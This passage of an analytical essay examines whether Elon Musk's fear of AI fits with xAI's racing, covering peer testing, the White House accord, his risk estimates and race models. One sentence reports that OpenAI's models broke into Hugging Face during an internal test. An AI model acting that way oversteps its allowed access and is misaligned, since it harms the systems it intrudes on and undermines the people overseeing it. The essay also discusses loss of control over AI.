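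Leaving out the Chinese companies would be worse for safety in one respect. In the summer, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached the frontier, and its developer let anyone download and modify it. A company can withdraw or repair a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Models like Kimi K3 therefore need testing before release more than any others.

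The lack of enforcement is the most serious weakness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself when a handful of companies are racing for customers and investors' money. He was writing about Amodei, who at least wanted governments to force other companies to accept evaluators. His question applies more strongly to Musk, who wanted governments to stay out until something had gone wrong and the company responsible had refused to act.

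Peer testing also comes too late to prevent the kind of incident Musk used to argue for it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a week of examination by rivals shortly before launch would not have stopped them. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might at least have noticed sooner. As companies come to use their strongest models to build the next ones, more of the danger will arise before release.

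Musk's best reply to all this is that peer testing is quick and cheap, needs no new law or treaty, and doesn't rule out anything stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic once briefly opened their models to each other for joint safety tests, to look for blind spots in their own evaluations. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted more such testing. I think peer testing would be a worthwhile addition to embedded evaluators or a standards body, but a weak replacement for them. Musk had reportedly just advised the president against the standards body.

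### Trump's rejection and the White House accord

Trump rejected the call for slower development almost immediately. During a visit to Ireland he said slowing down would give China an advantage, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the idea. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that the country already had one.

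Grech complained three days later that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had just taken. That is a little unfair to Musk, who told the All-In audience on the day of Trump's post that people should believe the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Musk did not defend slowing down, and he does not appear to have answered Trump.

David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, but xAI could have taken up the dare just as easily. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is less than Sacks demanded but would let outsiders check whether they were pacing their development. Musk made no such promise for xAI.

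On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, and six companies signed what he named the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external auditors, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

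The companies did not agree to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also did not adopt peer testing, since auditors, rather than rivals, do the outside checks.

The accord could still change more at xAI than at the other signatories, because xAI had fewer safety measures in place. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Reuters named SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the party to this agreement. A competent team and a real audit would help fix the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found at xAI in July.

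Board oversight will be weaker at SpaceX than elsewhere, because Musk chairs the board and controls most of the votes. If auditors find that xAI has released a model too early, they will report to a board that he can replace.

### Whether xAI slowed down or let rivals in

xAI has not announced any slowdown. Musk gave his interview to the All-In Summit from Memphis, where he was living in a trailer while he helped to install more AI chips. The company has gone on releasing models since July, and there is no public sign that it delayed one for the sake of safety.

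xAI also does not appear to have let a competitor test a model before release, though it did give independent evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that in the spring xAI signed a voluntary agreement for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test its models. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. These steps are useful, but xAI took them before Musk called for peer testing, and the agreement involves the kind of government review that he said in July he did not trust.

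This counts against Musk more than it would against most people with an untried proposal, because he said the companies could start immediately and he needed nobody's permission to do his part. xAI could have offered Anthropic and OpenAI a week to test its next model and challenged them to give xAI the same access to theirs. Anthropic took the first step of Amodei's plan alone on the day he published it. Musk's offer might have failed, or he may have made it privately, but a public offer would have had little downside and would have embarrassed any rival that refused.

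Amodei turned to legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for an AI law and lists what Anthropic had done voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the principles, which include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The review has separate parts on Anthropic's steps and on OpenAI's wish to pace, but none on xAI. Musk does not seem to have said whether he supports such a law.

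Musk continued to warn people about AI. In October he posted that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, himself included, according to *Elon Musk says many people are going to get one-shotted* (Mark, 2026). "One-shot" is slang for defeating someone with a single blow. xAI's safety framework has covered this danger since June.

### What Musk stood to gain

A slowdown at the frontier would seem to help a company that is behind. Fortune (2026) reported that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, said in June that xAI was on its "third restart" and that Musk had described its model-building as a train wreck. If Anthropic and OpenAI held back while xAI caught up, Musk would benefit, as he would have from a pause in 2023, but more so now because xAI has the computing power to use the time.

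If that were so, Musk should have embraced Amodei's plan, but he distanced himself from it within two days. His critics need a different explanation. One is that the plan would have put evaluators inside every frontier company, and they would have found more to report at xAI than at Anthropic. Another is that SpaceX had just sold shares on the promise of an enormous market for AI, and a slower industry would need fewer of the data centres SpaceX was building.

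Peer testing would suit xAI better. It would give a company in fourth or fifth place an early look at the world's best models, while its rivals would learn less from Grok. But it would also expose Grok to testers from the most safety-conscious laboratories, who would have strong reasons to publicise what they found. Given xAI's record, that is a considerable risk, and Musk's willingness to propose it is the best evidence that he is sincere.

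SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, which complicates Musk's interests further because SpaceX benefits when Anthropic grows. If slower development led Anthropic to train fewer large models, it might rent fewer chips, although safety research and serving customers also take computing power. If Anthropic slows down, Musk therefore gains as a competitor but may lose as a supplier, and it isn't obvious which matters more to him.

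The deal is also hard to reconcile with the counterweight argument. Musk said in 2023 that he was building xAI so that no single company would dominate AI, and he now supplies chips to Anthropic, which he calls the front-runner. On a charitable reading, someone who wanted the most careful laboratory to stay ahead could do more good by renting computers to Anthropic than by training Grok on them, because Anthropic has the best safety grades of the large American developers and xAI the worst. Musk does not seem to have given that as his reason, and he was still adding chips in Memphis for xAI's own use.

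## Is fear of AI compatible with racing to build it?

Musk thinks AI might kill everyone, and he is spending billions of dollars to build it faster. He has given several explanations for this, and they vary in quality.

### Musk's reasons for building AI

In a 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Musk said AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant than a spectator". 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about Grok's Hitler posts, includes the remark. Musk had described the same choice when he launched xAI in 2023. According to Summify's machine-generated summary of the talk, he had at first held back from AI and robots because he feared a "Terminator" scenario.

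He gave a different kind of reason that July, when he presented Grok 4. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but if not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Wanting to see it happen is a poor reason to build AI, because he could watch other people build it. Hetzner also quotes him calling the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

Musk spoke to Cursor's staff by video in mid-August 2026, on the day SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, which summarises the same report, says he also told them that AI was sure to become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. 董, in *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手*,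 adds that he used this to urge Cursor's thousand or more employees to hurry. The account comes from five anonymous insiders, so his exact wording is uncertain.

Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if people are bound to lose control of AI, it doesn't matter whether Musk builds it first. Musk had already answered this in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control" over machines vastly more intelligent than people, but that a developer could try to give them the right values. Parents can't control their grown children either, but how they raised them still matters. Musk has used this comparison himself. According to *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026), he told SpaceX's employees they would be Grok's "parents", because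 the company would train it on their work.

The Cursor remark is therefore coherent, but it justifies racing only if xAI is better than its rivals at giving AI good values. Landymore noticed that Musk did not seem to claim it was.

Musk also told Patel that he was not sure AI was his main worry. He wanted intelligence and consciousness to spread through the universe, "ideally" with humanity included, though he called himself "very pro-human". He still wants people to survive and prosper but no longer expects them to stay in charge, the issue he and Larry Page had quarrelled over.

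### His estimates of the risk

Musk's estimates of the chance of catastrophe have hardly moved since 2024:

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 10–20% that AI ends humanity |
| October 2024 | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | 20% chance of annihilation, 80% chance of a good outcome |
| March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" that robots annihilate humanity, within 5 to 10 years |
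| Mid-2025 | 80–90% chance of a good outcome |

Windows Central reported the first figure and Quiroz-Gutierrez the second. The two from early 2025 are in *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, and the last is in Summify's summary of the Y Combinator talk. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still gave Musk's figure as about 20%, and Dario Amodei's as 10–25%.

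Nobody has a reliable method for producing such numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess". Musk's consistency is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, but it is decent evidence that he did not become less afraid as xAI grew.

Musk treats it as close to certain that people will lose control of AI, so his figures are presumably estimates of the chance that it turns out badly once nobody controls it.

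### Testing the counterweight argument

Spelled out in full, the counterweight argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AI far more intelligent than people, whatever Musk does.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. Musk would build it more safely than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. He has a real chance of getting there first.
5. By joining the race he adds less danger than he removes.

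Suppose *w* is the chance that Musk wins the race, *d* is how much his winning would cut the risk of catastrophe, and *r* is the risk he adds by making everyone hurry. His entry reduces the total risk only if *w* × *d* is greater than *r*. If he has a 20% chance of winning, and winning would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, his entry must add less than 2 points of risk. If his chance of winning is only 5%, the limit falls to half a point. Even a tenth of a point of extinction risk amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

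A 20% chance of Musk winning looks generous but not absurd. He told Cursor's staff that Grok was behind, and in March 2026 he had written that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Gizmodo also cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own programmers often used Anthropic's model, Claude. But xAI has enormous computing power, and Cursor brings it engineers and customers.

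The term *d* is how much safer the outcome would be if xAI won the race instead of the company that otherwise would. If xAI is the less careful of the two, *d* is negative, and Musk's entry adds to the danger even if nobody else speeds up. The danger then grows with xAI's chance of winning. The Future of Life Institute's grades and xAI's record of releasing models suggest that xAI is the less careful company today.

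Musk's best defence is that an AI's values will matter more in the end than a company's paperwork. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists had been rigorous about physics without being good people to empower, and asked why a truth-seeking Grok would care about humanity. Musk replied that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are trying too, so Musk has to show that his approach is better than theirs. He praised Anthropic's work on seeing inside its models. When Patel asked what he was waiting for before expanding xAI's own research of that kind a hundredfold, Musk began to say that the company had several hundred people, then explained why he prefers "engineer" to "researcher".

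The answer also depends on who would win without him. In 2015 the likely winner was Google, and Musk had at least some reason to distrust its co-founder. By 2023 several companies were competing, including Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety. In 2026 he called Anthropic the front-runner. With each change, it has become harder for him to argue that the world needs another AI laboratory.

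Musk's defenders can fairly say that he adds little danger (*r* is small), because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would race each other without him. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people who race give up some safety for speed. For example, Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over safety limits, xAI and OpenAI stepped in to replace it. A company that insists on a safety limit has less bargaining power when a rival will work without it. But because OpenAI stepped in too, the Pentagon would probably have found a supplier without xAI.

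OpenAI, Musk's first counterweight, is a more serious warning because he later came to see it as a danger. He would have missed that danger if he had considered only the chance that OpenAI would win and do good.

The formula leaves out what Musk could achieve without winning. According to Summify, he told Y Combinator that he expected perhaps ten very powerful AIs and thought this safer than one, since they could keep each other in check. Owning a laboratory also gets him into meetings where companies and governments set policy. These benefits could justify entering the race even if he is unlikely to win, but only if he uses his influence to make AI safer, as he did by supporting SB 1047.

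### What extra competitors do to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety in a simplified race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

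A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At zero enmity a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains and loses in proportion to the cut:

- **Gain:** its chance of winning rises at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *se*/μ.
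- **Loss:** it wins one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and each of those wins is now more dangerous, so the loss is 1/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose 50% and five choose 20%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

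Extra teams don't always make things worse. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and with more teams it is less likely that a weak one wins. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting safety helps a lot (μ = 1) | 56% | 72% |
| Skill matters much more (μ = 5) | 3% | 1.3% |

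A defender of Musk could therefore argue that a fifth laboratory is harmless or even helpful, but only if skill decides the race and companies gain little by cutting corners.

The model raises another problem for the counterweight argument. Musk wanted to build AI because he thought it would be terrible if Google, and later OpenAI, won. In the model, that is high enmity, which makes every team less careful, so the race becomes more dangerous the more strongly someone in it believes that only he can be trusted with AI.

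In another version of the model, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 produces a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 a 70% chance. If Anthropic or OpenAI is in front, xAI would push the leader to take more risks by catching up, even if it never overtook. This is a possible drawback of Musk's plan for peer testing, which would show companies exactly how close their rivals were.

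These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down, that one team wins everything, that the race happens once, and that no government intervenes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster hurts every team equally.

Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Customers want AI that follows instructions, so some safety work helps a company compete. But it is too optimistic to assume, as the model does, that only the winner can cause a disaster. A poorly safeguarded AI system from a company in fifth place could still help someone make a weapon. xAI's carelessness could therefore do harm even if the company never wins the race.

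### Wanting rules while racing without them

Musk can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone while racing in its absence. Suppose that xAI and its rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, and that the numbers rank the outcomes for xAI from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Rivals hold back | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| xAI holds back | 3 | 1 |
| xAI races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for xAI whatever its rivals do. If they reason the same way, everyone races and gets a payoff of 2, though everyone would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the sensible response is to race while asking for a law that stops everyone from racing. Musk told the governors more or less this in 2017. He would be no more hypocritical than someone who votes for higher taxes but doesn't send the government extra money.

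Someone who becomes more afraid of AI may still choose to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors carry on "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". If a rival's AI would kill you as surely as your own, you can't save yourself by dropping out. Fear might therefore slow Musk down less than his critics expect.

The situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn more as their technology improves but may trigger a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. While the danger is low, each prefers to continue whatever the other does. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said something like this at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor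 paused, Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that.

Companies in that position need to see what their rivals do and to trust them. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each company can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably the kind of company that never stops, they may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can even backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

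The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so they will keep developing AI if, for example, another year of progress would raise profits by 30% at a 10% risk of disaster. Someone who also cared about everyone else's survival should want to stop much earlier.

Racing is therefore compatible with fear, but some conduct would still contradict what Musk says:

- **Opposing enforceable rules for everyone.** A person trapped in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome someone who can enforce restraint. Musk backed SB 1047, but he reportedly helped to defeat the regulator proposed in 2026.
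- **Skipping cheap precautions.** A race can explain why a company won't delay a model by six months. It can't explain why, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described, the company published nothing about its tests.
- **Making it harder for rivals to trust him.** If Musk would stop when others do, he should want them to know it. xAI could admit embedded evaluators without slowing down, but it has not promised to.
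- **Racing against a more careful leader.** Musk can justify this only if he thinks Anthropic's safety record is misleading or that his own AI would have better values.
- **Continuing after everyone else has verifiably stopped.** This would be the clearest contradiction, but no such stop has happened.

### The nine episodes compared

| Episode | His claim about risk | The rule he wanted | What he built or backed | His interest | The cost to him |
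|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warnings and grant, 2014–2017 | AI is probably the biggest existential threat | Some oversight, unspecified | DeepMind and Vicarious, as an investor | A view of the technology; public credit | A $10 million pledge |
| OpenAI, 2015–2018, and the 2026 trial | Google might control AI alone | None; he let a letter on regulation wait | OpenAI | Control of the laboratory | About $38 million, for no shares |
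| Pause letter, 2023 | People might lose control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months | xAI, founded that month | Time to catch up | None |
| Calls for a regulator and SB 1047, 2017–2024 | AI needs rules before it does harm | An agency that could halt development; later SB 1047 | OpenAI, then xAI and its first Memphis data centre | Rules that might hurt OpenAI more | Some annoyed allies; audits and possible penalties if the bill had passed |
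| xAI's conduct, 2023–2026 | An AI trained to lie is dangerous | xAI's own policies | Grok and the Memphis data centres | Speed, users and investment | Lawsuits and investigations, but little spending on safety |
| Trump administration, 2025–2026 | 10–20% chance of annihilation | None in public while in office | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Government business; blocking OpenAI's deals | Tesla's sales and a feud with Trump, neither over AI safety |
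| Laws and codes, 2025–2026 | Forcing AI to give false answers is dangerous | Europe's safety chapter, but not three state laws | Grok | Freedom over training data and outputs | Legal fees and some paperwork |
| Autonomous weapons, 2015–2026 | An arms race; possibly a world war | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | Grok for the military; reportedly drone software | Pentagon contracts | None visible |
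| Calls for restraint, 2026 | AI has become very dangerous | Peer testing, without enforcement | New Grok models; bought Cursor | Catching up; renting chips to Anthropic | None so far |

Across these episodes, Musk's claims about the danger of AI change less than what he gives up or risks by acting on them. Before 2018, when he had no AI laboratory of his own, he gave away tens of millions of dollars. Since he founded xAI, his support for SB 1047 has been his only position on AI safety that could have cost the company a lot.

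### How the four readings fare

The best evidence that Musk changed his mind is a post in which he said he had resisted AI for too long and had been "living in denial", and added "Now it is game on" (Outlook Business, *xAI CEO Musk Says He "Resisted AI Too Long"*). The post and his remark about hesitating over a "Terminator" suggest that he came to regret staying out. But the only period when he could have resisted building a frontier laboratory was between leaving OpenAI in 2018 and founding xAI in 2023. By then he had invested in DeepMind and urged OpenAI to go faster. He may have changed his mind about running a laboratory himself, but his fear of AI stayed much the same.

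The counterweight reading explains why Musk founded OpenAI and xAI, and why he could call for a pause while building a company. It fits xAI's conduct poorly, because a counterweight has to be at least as safe as whatever it balances. It also doesn't explain why he kept competing so hard in 2026 after deciding that Anthropic was ahead. A defender of this reading could answer that Musk wants several strong laboratories so that none dominates, but he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX had to get there first.

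Critics who attribute Musk's positions to self-interest can point to how much he now has at stake in AI. In spring 2023 he said his planned rival to ChatGPT would focus on truth-seeking "instead of profit", as Fortune (2023) put it. By August 2026, Hong reports, he expected AI to provide 99% of SpaceX's revenue within a few years. 浩然 (2026), in *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏*, notes that xAI had just finished the first stage of training Grok 4.8 when Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. But self-interest does not easily explain the 2015 grant, his support for SB 1047 or his distance from Amodei's full plan.

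Grech makes a sharper criticism that doesn't depend on knowing Musk's motives. He compares what Musk and Altman lost for their words with what Anthropic lost for its limits on military use, and he accuses both men of cowardice for staying silent after Trump attacked pacing. The charge doesn't quite fit Musk, who was brave enough to quarrel with Trump over other things, though he didn't do so over AI, which he says might kill everyone.

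Musk believes people will lose control of AI, and he seems resigned to it, judging by his remark about being alive to see what happens. But he does not seem resigned to a bad outcome, or act as if he has given up on influencing how AI turns out. He proposed peer testing in detail, and in February he told Patel that the right values could still make the future good.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence for decades, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single motive. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) argues that sincere worry and self-interest are mixed together in everyone involved, and that people tell themselves their motives are more coherent than they are. This is probably true of Musk, but it is too easy an explanation, because a mixture of motives can explain anything he does.

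The readings do differ on a case that has not yet arisen. Suppose xAI trains a model that would put it ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, and its new auditors advise holding the model back for three months. Musk should wait if he built xAI as a counterweight, since winning carelessly would defeat that purpose, but he will release the model if he mainly wants to win.
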